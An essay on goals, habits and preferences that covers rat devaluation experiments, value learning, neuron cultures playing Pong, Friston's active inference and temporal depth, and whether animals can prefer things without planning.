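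Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat, and that grooming, the only other thing to do in the box, is worth 0.2. A rat with stored values adjusts the value of pressing after every press:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

If the habitual rat's value for pressing starts at 0 and every press brings a pellet, the value reaches 0.995, or about 1, after 50 presses. A planning rat calculates the value by multiplying the probability that a press brings a pellet (1) by the pellet's present worth (also 1). So both rats value pressing at about 1, and both press.

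Now the experimenter takes the lever away and makes the pellets disgusting, so that their worth falls to 0.

| | Stored value of pressing | Planner's value of pressing | Value of grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.2 |
| After the illness | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 |
| After 16 presses without food | 0.19 | 0 (it has not pressed) | 0.2 |

The stored value changes only after a press, and the rat has not pressed since it was ill. When the lever returns, this rat therefore presses as it did before the illness. It takes 16 unrewarded presses for grooming to become the better option, whereas the planner grooms from the start.

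A planner that still liked the pellets would eventually stop pressing too, because each unrewarded press would lower its estimate of the chance of getting one. Pressing therefore declines in every group during the test, and the evidence is the difference between groups. The example also shows why giving food would spoil the test. If every press brought a nasty pellet worth −1, the stored value would drop below 0.2 after only five presses, and the two rats would soon be hard to tell apart.

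### Why an unchanging world hides the difference

Stored values alone can lead a rat to pass up food now for better food later, so a system that has only stored values need not be short-sighted. Suppose a rat in a maze can turn left for half a pellet, worth 0.5, or turn right and pass through three empty chambers to reach a whole pellet, worth 1, on its fourth move. If each move of delay reduces a reward's worth by a tenth, the right turn is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.729, so the rat should turn right.

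A planner can work this out from a map of the maze, but a rat with stored values needs several trips to learn it. For simplicity, suppose that after each move the rat replaces the move's stored value with any reward it received plus 0.9 times the best value stored for the place it has reached. On its first trip to the right, only the last move acquires a value, which is 1. On the second trip the move before it acquires a value of 0.9, on the third trip the one before that gets 0.81, and on the fourth trip the right turn itself gets 0.729. From then on, the rat ignores the half pellet beside it and goes through the empty chambers. Its table holds only a number for each move. The table doesn't represent the pellet at the end, which affects those numbers only because the rat found it there on earlier trips.

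The example illustrates a general result. Suppose that a system always observes the full state of its world, that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and the action taken, and that these dependencies never change. If there are finitely many states and actions, and later rewards count for less by a fixed proportion, the long-run value of taking action a in state s satisfies

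Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount (0.9 in the maze), and P is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. Q(s,a) already includes everything about the future that matters to the choice, so a system with the right values can simply take the action with the highest one. No other strategy, including planning many steps ahead, does better in the long run. The best policy can therefore be a simple rule from state to action, like the rules that seeds have evolved.

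If the pellets change sides after every trip, the view from the start of the maze no longer gives the full state, and the rat also needs to remember where it last found food. A table with separate rows for "left last time" and "right last time" would be enough, so the task takes memory but not prediction.

Watching a rat in an unchanging maze doesn't show whether it has foresight, so an experimenter has to change something to tell the planner from the rat with the table. Suppose both rats eat the far pellets in another room and get sick. The planner now values the right turn at 0 and takes the half pellet on its next visit. The other rat still values the right turn at 0.729. It goes through the empty chambers four more times, while the loss of value moves back to the start one move at a time, and turns left on the fifth visit. Heyes and Dickinson similarly argue that when evolution has adapted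 an animal well to its surroundings, its behaviour there will look rational even if it has no beliefs or desires. Researchers therefore have to see what the animal does when its actions have unusual results.

### When pressing becomes a habit

Rats do not always pass the devaluation test. In an experiment Adams reported the year before the successful one, rats had one session in which every press brought a sugar pellet, then four half-hour sessions in which a pellet became available about once a minute. After learning to dislike the pellets, they pressed as often as rats that still liked them. Nelson points out that they pressed less when the experimenter later delivered pellets again, so they had learned the aversion.

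In 1982 Adams found that devaluation reduced lever pressing in moderately trained rats but not in extensively trained ones. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, puts the training needed for this change in such experiments at about 360 rewarded presses. After that, the rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse if offered it. Psychologists call such pressing a habit.

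The amount of training cannot be the only cause, because Adams's rats in 1980 had received only about 120 pellets in the sessions where pellets became available once a minute. Perez and Dickinson attribute that result to the schedule of rewards. On an interval schedule, like the one in 1980, a pellet becomes available after some time, and the next press collects it. On a ratio schedule, which Adams and Dickinson used in 1981, every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues trained separate groups of rats on the two schedules and matched the chance that a press would produce a pellet. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule.

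Perez and Dickinson's explanation is that an interval schedule gives a rat little evidence that pressing matters. If one press in 20 pays off, a rat that doubles its rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles its income from 0.5 to 1 pellet a minute. For interval schedules they give the formula

Y = B/(tB + a)

where Y is the rate of pellets, B is the rate of pressing, t is the average interval and a is a constant. If t is one minute and a is 1, doubling the rate from 10 to 20 presses raises the income only from 0.91 to 0.95 pellets a minute. On this account the rat's belief that pressing causes food fades, and the habit takes over. A delay between press and pellet should weaken the belief too. A 2019 experiment by Urcelay and Jonkman found that a delay of 20 seconds was enough to make rats insensitive to devaluation.

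Bouton doubts that this is the full explanation. In his laboratory's experiments, rats could earn pellets only while a tone was on. They pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 without it. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, nearly three times as many as usually produce a habit, devaluation still reduced their pressing. The tone lasted 30 seconds and the average interval before a pellet became available was also 30 seconds, so only about half the tones brought any food. When every tone brought at least one pellet and the total number of pellets stayed the same, rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

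### How separate are the two systems?

Habits are also easier to undo than one would expect if practice replaced a goal with a reflex. Bouton describes rats that had practised until devaluation no longer affected their pressing. It affected them again after a single session with sugar pellets in place of the usual grain, or grain in place of sugar, and also after an unexpected meal of some other kind of pellet just before the test. In another experiment, rats had a little training in one box and much more in a second, and then learned to dislike the pellets in both. At the same stage of training, these rats pressed less in the first box because of their dislike, as planners would, but still pressed out of habit in the second.

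So the rats still knew that pressing brings pellets, even when they were not using that knowledge. Bouton argues that this is a problem for Perez and Dickinson's model, which he reads as assuming that forming a habit erases the knowledge. Nelson's experiments also suggest that habits depend on stability. Habits formed as the rats settled into a steady rate of pressing, and a change in the schedule or the size of the reward made well-trained rats sensitive to devaluation again.

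The infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the rat's brain, may matter for any well-practised action, whether or not the action has a goal. Shutting it down made rats do less of an action they had practised extensively, while shutting down the neighbouring prelimbic cortex reduced an action they had practised moderately. These results at first seemed to support a division between habits and goal-directed actions, but Bouton reports that devaluation reduced both actions in these rats, so neither was a habit.

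Long practice doesn't always produce a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many experiments, actions were still sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol less if they had just had some, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Between the two tests, some rats became more sensitive to devaluation and others less.

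The evidence that practice turns people's actions into habits is weaker still. One early experiment found that extra training made people insensitive to devaluation, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to induce habits in people. Repetition also failed to make responses more habitual in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*. Participants did say that their responses felt more automatic, and those who said so tended to make more slips, meaning responses that no longer earned anything of value. Habits may take weeks or months to form, longer than most experiments last. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits using a test in which responding prevented the reward.

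Bouton explains the failures differently, suggesting that people may have formed habits in these experiments before something in the procedure switched them back to goal-directed action. This is possible, since surprises have this effect on rats. But unless someone identifies the cause of the switch and removes it, the suggestion could explain away any failure to find a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers may also mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they have not devalued the outcome enough. In the earlier example, if the illness had reduced a pellet's value only from 1 to 0.6, pressing would still have been better than grooming. The planner would have kept pressing, and its pressing would have looked like a habit. Continued pressing is therefore good evidence of a habit only if the experimenter also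 checks that the animal no longer wants the food. The drop in pressing that Adams and Dickinson found is less ambiguous, because a rat that used only stored values would have had no reason to treat the two types of pellet differently.

### Does a habit still have a goal?

Past rewards selected the rat's habit of pressing a lever for getting food, so that is the habit's function, and the habit would fail at it if the lever were broken. This remains true after the food is devalued. If pressing the lever then delivers a pellet, the habit has performed its function, even though the rat doesn't take the pellet.

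However, the habit does not represent a goal. Its stored value of 1 would be the same if pressing had produced an equally valuable sugar solution, so the value does not specify what the rat is pressing for. It also ranks movements, not outcomes, so it is hard to count as a preference for food. The rat does have preferences about food, since it refuses the pellet, but they no longer control its pressing.

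This conflict is familiar in people. Bouton recalls driving towards his laboratory one day before he realised that it was Sunday and he had meant to go to the grocery store. Nelson cites a man who was on his way to get his car out and stopped to put on his gardening jacket and Wellington boots. Bouton's drive was a mistake because he wanted to be somewhere else. The habit itself worked perfectly, so a creature with only habits would have had nothing to correct. A thermostat or a bacterium can malfunction, but it cannot be absent-minded because it has no separate goal for its behaviour to conflict with.

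Habitual actions can be part of pursuing a goal. A driver on her way to the shop may change gear dozens of times without thinking about it. Those gear changes serve her goal, because if she learned that the shop was shut, she would stay at home and not make them. Her plan determines when she uses her habits. The overtrained rat's pressing might likewise be part of a larger plan to get food, but then it should stop when the rat no longer wants the food the lever delivers.

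## Neurons playing Pong: from reaction to planning

An experimenter can put a rat off a pellet because rats already like food, but a layer of neurons in a dish has no body to feed and no known likes or dislikes. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, reported that such cultures could learn to play a simple version of Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The team, which included Friston, gave the neurons no reward in the usual sense. They reasoned from the free energy principle that neurons would come to avoid whatever made their input unpredictable, so they followed every missed ball with random input.

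### The dish and the game

Kagan and colleagues grew neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, typically 800,000 to a million cells per chip. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by which of them were active and how fast they pulsed. Other electrodes recorded activity in two "motor" regions. Activity in one region moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down. The experimenters fixed this layout in advance, so a culture could play well only if its activity reorganised to suit the layout.

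When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and the game went on. When the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball started again in a random direction.

For comparison, the team ran the game with chips that held no cells, with cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and with a computer that moved the paddle at random. Across 399 sessions, they compared the first five minutes with the next fifteen. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved, with longer rallies and fewer missed opening balls. Human neurons started worse than the empty chips and ended slightly better than mouse neurons. Moving the paddle more did not explain the improvement, since the random paddle moved most and played no better than the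 other controls.

A further 486 sessions compared three feedback conditions. Some cultures received the burst and the noise as before. Others received silence instead, after which the ball restarted in a random direction. For the rest, a missed ball bounced and carried on, so missing made no difference. Only the cultures given the burst and the noise improved significantly during a session, although those given silence outplayed those given no feedback. Kagan and colleagues think this fits their theory, because a random restart is itself unpredictable, though less so than a restart with noise.

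Their measurements of the neurons' own activity matched their predictions less well. They used its entropy as a stand-in for average surprise. It was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the noise, as they had predicted. But relative to the number of nerve impulses, entropy was even higher after silence than after noise, although the cultures learned less from silence. The team calls these results supportive but not conclusive. The cultures also showed no robust learning from one day to the next, and seemed to start afresh each session.

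The article describes the behaviour as goal-directed, but calls the goal "externally defined". The experimenters decided that hitting the ball counts as success. If they had delivered the noise after hits and the burst after misses, the same theory would predict that a culture learns to dodge the ball. So if the neurons favour anything, it is probably a kind of input, which is linked to Pong only because the experimenters chose which events in the game produce it.

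### What "sentient" meant

Thirty researchers formally objected to the title's claim of sentience. Their paper, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), challenged the conclusion that the neurons' behaviour was "intelligent and sentient" and defended the negative reaction of many scientists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work robust but described the results as simple circuit responses. They did not surprise her, because networks in the brain also learn this way.

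Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical, deflationary sense, just as "surprise" in this theory means only improbability. They accepted that they had left out some earlier work and proposed that articles of this kind include glossaries. Kagan told the science magazine Cosmos that the team had debated the word at length, and the team stressed that they did not mean consciousness by it. Cosmos compared the cultures' responses to the knee-jerk reflex.

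The comparison is awkward for the theory because the article contains two standards for sentience, and a knee jerk fails the more demanding one. The article's short definition requires only that a system respond to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. *E. coli* arguably meets that standard, since methylation adjusts its receptors as it swims. But Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, point out that the article also requires a sentient system to predict how its actions will affect its surroundings. (They argue for caution with such research because more advanced systems might become conscious, though this one may not be.) To judge temporal depth, we need to know whether the neurons predict the results of their actions, not whether they feel anything.

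The improvement in play does not settle this. Kagan and colleagues mention that the steady burst may stabilise connections between neurons and the noise may disrupt them. Suppose the ball is low and neurons that move the paddle down happen to fire. The paddle hits the ball, and the burst strengthens the connections that were just active, so the paddle is more likely to move down the next time the ball is low. This mechanism is close to Thorndike's account of the rat at the lever, and it requires no prediction. The team also noticed that after a hit, before the ball had reached the far wall, the paddle often moved to where the ball would return. Either foresight or a learned link between an early signal and a movement could produce this behaviour.

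Friston and colleagues argue that learning from reward cannot explain the cultures' play, because nobody knows what a culture finds rewarding. But a burst that strengthens whatever came before it would act as a reward even if nobody knew it did. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* cites the experiment as apparent evidence that living neural tissue has beliefs about the future as well as the present, which again assumes that the neurons were predicting the results of their actions. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares how much experience the cultures and deep reinforcement learning each need. In deep reinforcement learning, a many-layered artificial neural network learns from reward. A culture that needed very little experience might still be learning without foresight, since a single strong burst can change a connection.

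### Reactive, "sentient" and "intentional"

In their 2023 paper, Friston and colleagues divide behaviour into three classes. Reactive behaviour covers reflexes and maintaining set points. A reactive system acts to produce the sensations its model predicts, without anticipating what else the action will lead to. "Sentient" behaviour depends on a model of how each possible action would change what the system senses. "Intentional" behaviour also depends on an end state, which may be many steps away and is a hidden cause of the system's sensations rather than a sensation itself. They say that these terms have precise but narrow meanings, and leave open whether the terms bear on experience.

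They suggest that insects might be "sentient" and mammals "intentional". They place the neuron cultures with the insects.

The line between reactive and "sentient" behaviour is less clear than the definitions suggest. One of their examples of a reactive system chooses actions from a table of stored values, like the rat with a habit. Another uses KL control, which predicts the states each action will lead to and picks the action whose predicted states come closest to the preferred ones. This system differs from their "sentient" agents mainly in having no uncertainty about its present state, so the boundary seems to depend partly on how a system handles uncertainty and not only on whether it looks ahead.

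The definition of intentional behaviour also rules out babies. Friston and colleagues write that a baby has no precise model of hidden states and so could not act intentionally. But most people would say that a baby who crawls round a sofa to get to a toy has a goal, which suggests that the definition describes one way of pursuing goals rather than goals in general.

### Risk and ambiguity

A "sentient" agent gives each possible action a score, its expected free energy, and favours actions with low scores. Friston and colleagues write the score for the next step as

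G(u) = KL[Q(o|u) || P(o|c)] − E[log Q(o|s,u)]

Here u is the action, s is the hidden state that would follow it, and o is the observation this state would produce. Q stands for the agent's predictions, and P(o|c) stands for its prior preferences over observations. E is an average over the states and observations the agent predicts.

Friston and colleagues call the divergence the risk. It is zero if the action would bring each observation exactly as often as the agent prefers, and it grows as the predictions depart from the preferences. The rest of the formula, including its minus sign, is the ambiguity. It measures how uncertain the observation would still be if the agent knew the hidden state. Thick fog is ambiguous in this sense, because the view is much the same whether or not there is a house ahead. (A fuller version of the formula also rewards actions that would teach the agent how its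 surroundings work.)

In a version of Pong with one electrode, the agent can move its paddle to meet the ball or leave the paddle where it is. If it moves the paddle, it expects the ball to bounce left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. The electrode will be on at the next step if the ball bounces left and off if it bounces right. If the agent leaves the paddle where it is, it will miss the ball, and the electrode will be on or off at random.

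Suppose the agent prefers "on" nine times out of ten. The risk of moving is 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1), or 0.04, and there is no ambiguity because the signal depends entirely on the ball's direction. The risk of leaving the paddle is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. Noise has an ambiguity of log 2, or 0.69. The table shows these scores and two variations.

| | Move: risk + ambiguity | Leave: risk + ambiguity |
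|---|---|---|
| Prefers "on" 90% of the time | 0.04 + 0 = 0.04 | 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20 |
| No preference between "on" and "off" | 0.19 + 0 = 0.19 | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 |
| No preference, and certain that the ball will bounce left | 0.69 + 0 = 0.69 | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 |

The theory makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(−G), where G is the action's score. The agent that prefers "on" therefore moves 76% of the time. An agent with no preference still moves 62% of the time, although nobody has told it to hit the ball. It moves because a hit will produce a signal that shows where the ball went, while noise shows nothing. This is roughly the theory's explanation for why a culture might play Pong without any preference about the game.

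The last row shows that an agent without preferences does not always avoid noise. In this formula, having no preference means preferring "on" and "off" equally often, so a signal that is certain to be "on" carries a risk of 0.69. If the agent already knows where the ball will go, that signal tells it nothing new and is no better than noise. An agent without preferences in this example therefore seeks information rather than predictability itself. Friston and colleagues say that their simulated player avoids misses because they are ambiguous, but in a case like this one, ambiguity gives the agent a reason to avoid a miss only if a hit would tell it something.

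The agent in the middle row also has a preference in the broad sense, because it favours hitting the ball. Its prior preferences do not include hitting the ball, so they do not cover everything it favours.

### Working back from an intended state

An agent that scores only the next step has trouble when that step doesn't indicate what comes later. Friston and colleagues add a method called backward induction, which starts from the goal. The agent lists every state from which it could reach the intended state in one move. It then lists every state from which it could reach one of those, and repeats this until a list includes its present state. The number of lists is the number of moves to the goal, and the lists show which next states are on a shortest path. The agent then adds a heavy penalty to actions that lead to any other state.

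Suppose a visitor in a museum's entrance hall wants to reach the café. The hall opens onto a shop and a gallery. The shop is next to the café and smells of coffee, but no door connects them. The gallery leads to a staircase, which leads to the café. The visitor works backwards from the café to the staircase, then the gallery, then the hall, and finds that the café is three moves away and that she should go into the gallery first. If she only liked the smell of coffee and looked one room ahead, she would probably go into the shop and stay there.

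The method is fast because it records only whether a move is possible, not how likely it is to succeed. It counts any move whose probability is above a small threshold as possible, so at this stage it treats a risky path the same as a safe one. It needs accurate knowledge of which states lead to which, and an intended state that someone or something has specified.

### Pong, a maze and a puzzle

Friston and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations, beginning with a stand-in for the neuron culture. The game had a board of 5 by 6 squares, and the simulated player received 30 signals, one for each square. At the start it did not know how the game produced these signals or that it could control the paddle. It missed the ball for the first 150 steps. As it learned that missing led to random signals, it began to avoid missing. After about a minute of simulated time it managed rallies of up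 to seven returns.

On a board of 8 by 4 squares, the ball travelled further sideways and came back sooner, and the player never managed more than four returns in a row. It did not look far ahead, so it tried to avoid a miss only when one was imminent, and by then the paddle was often too far away. Friston and colleagues then made hitting the ball an intended state and let the player work backwards from it. The player kept up rallies of four to six returns after about a minute and played fluently after about three.

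They argue that the cultures were "sentient" but not "intentional", because no culture became that fluent. This is weak evidence, since people with definite goals also play badly, and the cultures received much coarser information than most animals do. It is equally uncertain whether the cultures predicted one step ahead, as the simulated player did. Both produced short rallies, but a network whose connections were strengthened by bursts might also do so.

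Another simulated agent explored a maze of white and black squares. It could sense only the colour of the square it was on, and black squares were unpleasant. At first it had no target and went wherever it had most to learn, so it visited every square before returning to any. Then the programmers gave it a target. When it mildly preferred white to black, with odds of about 3 to 1, it took a short cut across a black square, but at odds of about 55 to 1 it took a route of about 20 steps that avoided black squares.

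The agent had the same goal in both runs, and only its preferences about how to reach it changed. Similarly, a person can be set on getting home and still avoid the road with the barking dog.

The last simulation used a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the player moves four coloured balls between three pillars until they match a target arrangement. There were 360 possible arrangements. One agent preferred the sight of the target, so it favoured arrangements that looked similar. It solved problems of up to four moves but failed at longer ones, which often require the player to move balls that already look correctly placed. The other agent had the target as an intended state and solved all 100 problems it received, including some that took eight moves or more.

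Both agents scored only their next move, but the successful one could plan up to 64 moves ahead because backward induction had already ruled out the dead ends. Planning depth therefore has no single measure here, since an agent can examine one step in detail and represent the rest only roughly.

### Preferring an observation, intending a state

In this scheme, preferences are about what the agent observes throughout its path, while goals are only about the hidden state it ends up in. A "sentient" agent therefore has preferences but no goals, even though it also plans.

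The scheme gives no strong reason to deny that reactive systems have preferences. In active inference, a prior preference is a prediction about sensations that the system acts to make true, and reactive systems also act this way. If a "sentient" agent's prior over observations is a preference, we need a further argument to show that a thermostat's set point is not. Friston and colleagues show what planning adds to the use of such a prior, but that doesn't settle what makes it a preference.

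The difference between observations and hidden states matters in its own right, because goals about hidden states are closer to what people ordinarily mean by a goal. A mother whose son is travelling wants him to be safe, not merely to receive a message that he is. If she found out that someone had forged the message, she would be frightened again. An agent that preferred only the message would have no reason to mind the forgery. A thermostat is similar, because holding a lamp next to its coil will turn off the heating even if the room is still cold.

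But Friston and colleagues combine this difference with another, whether the agent works back from a distant end. An agent can have one feature without the other. The mother's goal concerns a hidden state even if one phone call achieves it, and an agent could plan twenty moves ahead just to receive a pleasant signal. Friston and colleagues change both features at once in their comparisons, so the better results of the "intentional" agents do not show how much each contributes.

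### "Strange" particles

Friston also has an account of agents that starts from physics. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) uses "particle" for anything that a Markov blanket separates from its surroundings. Some particles are inert: they have no active states, so nothing inside them can influence what lies outside. Particles with active states are "ordinary" if those states influence the internal states directly, and "strange" if they do so only through the senses.

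The inside of a strange particle therefore has no direct access to what the particle is doing. In the language of the theory, it has to infer its own actions, as it infers everything else outside. Similarly, someone who wakes up with a numb arm can try to lift it, but has to look to find out whether it has moved.

A strange particle must also be "conservative", meaning that random fluctuations have no appreciable effect on it, so it always takes its most probable path. The improbability of a path can be written as an expected cost minus an expected gain in information, the same form as expected free energy. The particle will therefore look as if it chooses its actions for their results and for what they will reveal. Friston and his co-authors say that strange particles "may be apt" for describing agents.

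A system can look as if it plans without planning. A thermostat's switch affects its coil only through the heater, the room and the coil's own temperature, so the thermostat seems to have the pattern of influences of a strange particle. If the thermostat is reliable enough, fluctuations hardly matter either. Yet it doesn't compare possible futures. Planning may require a system to infer its own actions, but the fact that those actions are hidden from its inside does not by itself show that it plans.

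*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* generally supports the theory but raises a related doubt about the step from beliefs about the present to a most likely path into the future. It suggests treating active inference as inspired by the free energy principle, not derived from it. On that view, a modeller has to assume that an agent has preferences about the future, because those preferences don't follow from the physics of boundaries.

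### A heating controller that plans

Engineers can build temporal depth into a device that has nothing at stake. Suppose the owner of the room in the thermostat example lets it cool to 14 °C overnight but wants it to be 20 °C at seven in the morning. Her new controller has estimates of how fast the room loses heat and how much heat the heater supplies. At midnight it receives a weather forecast and works back from seven o'clock.

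If the forecast for dawn is 5 °C, the controller calculates that warming the room will take 22 minutes and plans to start at 6:38. If the forecast is −5 °C, the room will lose heat faster and take 34 minutes to warm. The controller then rejects 6:38, because the room would reach only about 18 °C by seven, and plans to start at 6:26.

This controller represents a state that does not yet exist and acts to bring it about, so it has a represented goal. It would also count as "intentional" by the technical definition if its target is the temperature of the room and not the reading on a sensor. If it checks its predictions, it can also recover from the electrician's mistake that made the thermostat fail. When someone connects an air conditioner in place of the heater, the controller will detect that the room is getting colder instead of warmer and can switch the machine off.

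So if temporal depth is enough for a real goal, the controller has one. One could object that the controller is not a self-organising system, because engineers built it. That is true, but anyone who objects on these grounds no longer treats depth as enough, and has to explain what self-organisation adds. The most likely answer is that a self-organising system such as a cell has to keep acting to exist. The controller does not, and like the thermostat, it is no worse off if the room stays cold.

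The heating controller's model of the future lets it pursue an end by new means and give up means that will fail, which a thermostat and a bacterium cannot do. But the model does not make that end matter to the controller. Nave's example of the electricity control centre, which forecasts demand without caring whether the lights stay on, raised the same difficulty. Anyone who thinks that a preference must matter to whatever has it will conclude that planning is not sufficient for having one.

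### Is the plan in the system?

The owner might save money by buying a simple timer instead. An engineer could run the controller's calculation once for each likely forecast and store the results in the timer, such as 6:38 for 5 °C, 6:34 for 0 °C and 6:26 for −5 °C. In normal use, the two devices would switch on the heater at the same times. An observer could describe either as choosing the action with the lowest expected free energy, but the timer doesn't compare actions. It looks up the result of planning the engineer did, much as the habitual rat relies on stored values.

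Changing the heater would distinguish the controller from the timer. If the new heater is twice as powerful, the room needs only about ten minutes of heating at −5 °C. The controller has a single estimate of the heater's strength, and once it corrects that estimate, all its plans change, including those for weather it has not yet encountered. The timer will keep starting at 6:26 until someone replaces its entries one by one. *Mind Everywhere* argues that, in general, only experiments that disturb a system can establish such abilities, not observation alone.

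Friston and colleagues' simulated Pong player plainly contains a model. The programmers can point to the numbers that link 40 hidden states to the 30 signals on the board, and could change them. A culture of neurons has no such labelled parts. Friston and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the free energy principle quantitatively predicted how the activity and connections of cultured neurons would change as they learned. Those predictions concerned variational free energy, which scores present input, so they do not show that a culture scores the actions it might take next.

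An experiment modelled on the one with rats could test this. Once a culture was playing well, the experimenter could disconnect the paddle and follow every steady burst with noise, so that the burst became a signal for noise. The experimenter would then reconnect the paddle and let the culture play without any feedback. A culture that predicted both the burst and the noise after it should hit the ball less often than one that had received the same bursts and noise at unrelated times. If hits had only strengthened certain connections, the two cultures should hit the ball equally often. The whole experiment would have to fit into a single session, because the cultures do not seem to remember the game the next day.

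## An animal that lives in the present: preferences without plans

Few people doubt that a cow has feelings, though a layer of neurons in a dish probably has none. Suppose a cow feels pain, hunger and comfort but has no idea that it will exist tomorrow. It would be almost the opposite of the planning heating controller, which has a goal but presumably no feelings. If such a cow can still prefer one state to another, preferences do not require temporal depth, even if goals do. Whether real animals live only in the present, as people often say, is a separate question, and the evidence is less clear than the saying suggests.

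### Viruses and vegans

Such a cow is unlikely on Friston's view, because he makes temporal depth a condition of consciousness as well as of purpose. He regards conscious experience as a form of inference, but inference alone cannot be enough, because a virus also makes inferences in his thin sense of the word and he doubts that it is conscious. A vegan, unlike a virus, has a model of what her actions will bring about. Friston says that systems with such models have beliefs about "what it is like to act", which makes it more plausible to call them conscious.

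Friston supports this with observations of patients. Unconscious people respond only with reflexes, which deal with the here and now. Researchers who study patients with minimal consciousness often ask them to imagine doing something, such as playing tennis. He suggests that the depth of a person's model shrinks in sleep and grows again on waking.

However, planning may occur without feeling. A chess program and the heating controller both compare the results of possible actions, yet neither gives anyone much reason to think it feels anything. An estimate of what an action will lead to is different from an experience of acting, and the phrase "what it is like to act" runs the two together. Friston could answer that a self-conscious system must also distinguish what it caused from what something else caused. But an engineer could give the controller a light sensor, so that it could work out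 how much of the warming came from its heater and how much from the sun. This would improve its forecasts without convincing many people that it had begun to feel. (The technical label "sentient behaviour", which Friston and colleagues apply to agents that predict what they will sense, does not settle the matter either.)

Feeling also seems possible without planning. When a cramp wakes someone at night, she is in pain before she has thought of anything to do about it. A dreamer can be terrified while planning nothing and hardly responding to the room, so responsiveness is an unreliable guide to consciousness. Similarly, a patient who passes the tennis test is probably aware, but one who fails may still feel pain and be unable to follow the instruction.

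A defender of Friston could say that even the cramp involves a little temporal depth, because the brain constantly predicts the results of movements a fraction of a second ahead. That may be true, but it weakens the contrast between viruses and vegans. If a fraction of a second is enough for consciousness, the vegan's concern about distant consequences is irrelevant, and a fish or an insect might qualify as easily as she does. Friston leaves open whether his distinction will be useful.

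### Pain as a command or an evaluation

Pain is the most promising example of a preference about the present. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that pain is a command to protect part of the body. When a cow steps on a nail, its pain amounts to something like "keep your weight off this foot". The cow may or may not obey, but commands are not true or false, and this one includes no prediction of what would happen if the cow stood on the foot.

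David Bain and others defend a rival account, in which an unpleasant pain is an evaluation. It represents something happening in the body as bad for the creature that feels it. An evaluation can be mistaken, as when someone feels pain in a leg they lost years ago. This kind of evaluation can also be limited to what is happening now.

On both accounts, the cow can have a preference without a goal. The pain makes the cow favour keeping its foot off the ground, and this guides what it does. That distinguishes the preference from a mere need, such as a flame's need for oxygen. The pain gives the cow something to get away from but no particular state to reach. The cow can lift the foot, limp or lie down without representing a healed foot or a later time when the pain has gone.

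An animal that wants a pain to stop doesn't necessarily represent the end of the pain as a future event. One might object that the desire is already about the future, since the pain can stop only at a later moment. But the same is true of any command, because obeying it takes time. In *E. coli*, a rise in CheY-P amounts to an instruction to turn, and the cell has no model of where turning will lead.

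That comparison also raises a problem for the command account. If a command about the present were enough for a preference that matters to its owner, the bacterium would have one. The account therefore has to explain why the cow's command hurts, since an order to move is not unpleasant in itself. The evaluative account has to explain why people sensibly take painkillers for injuries they know are healing, which they do because the pain is itself bad for them. If pain only reported that something is wrong, taking a painkiller would seem foolish, because it would remove the report without fixing the problem.

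So neither account shows that commands or evaluations are enough for feeling. But if the cow feels pain, both explain how that pain can be about the present and still guide the cow's behaviour.

Animals can also weigh present demands against each other. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported giving hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs left, but fewer did so when the shell was of a kind that hermit crabs prefer. A fixed reflex to shock would not explain this difference. The experiment shows that an animal's choice can depend on how it ranks its circumstances, and the result can be explained without assuming that the crab compares futures. It does not prove that crabs feel pain, because an engineer could build a device that combined two signals in this way.

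### Good moments without a good life

If an animal's preferences concern only the present, its life may go well or badly only at particular moments. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman (1991) defends this view of cows. He begins by denying that the value of a person's life is the sum of how well off she is at each moment.

Suppose we score four successive periods of one life 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of another 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both add up to 20, but Velleman expects most people to think the life that improves is better. He thinks this is because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Ten unhappy years of marriage may be wasted if the couple divorce, but may become the foundation of later happiness if they resolve their problems. The life of someone who saves their marriage can therefore be better than that of someone who divorces and remarries, even if both are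 equally happy from day to day. So a person has an interest in doing well at each moment and a separate interest in having a good life.

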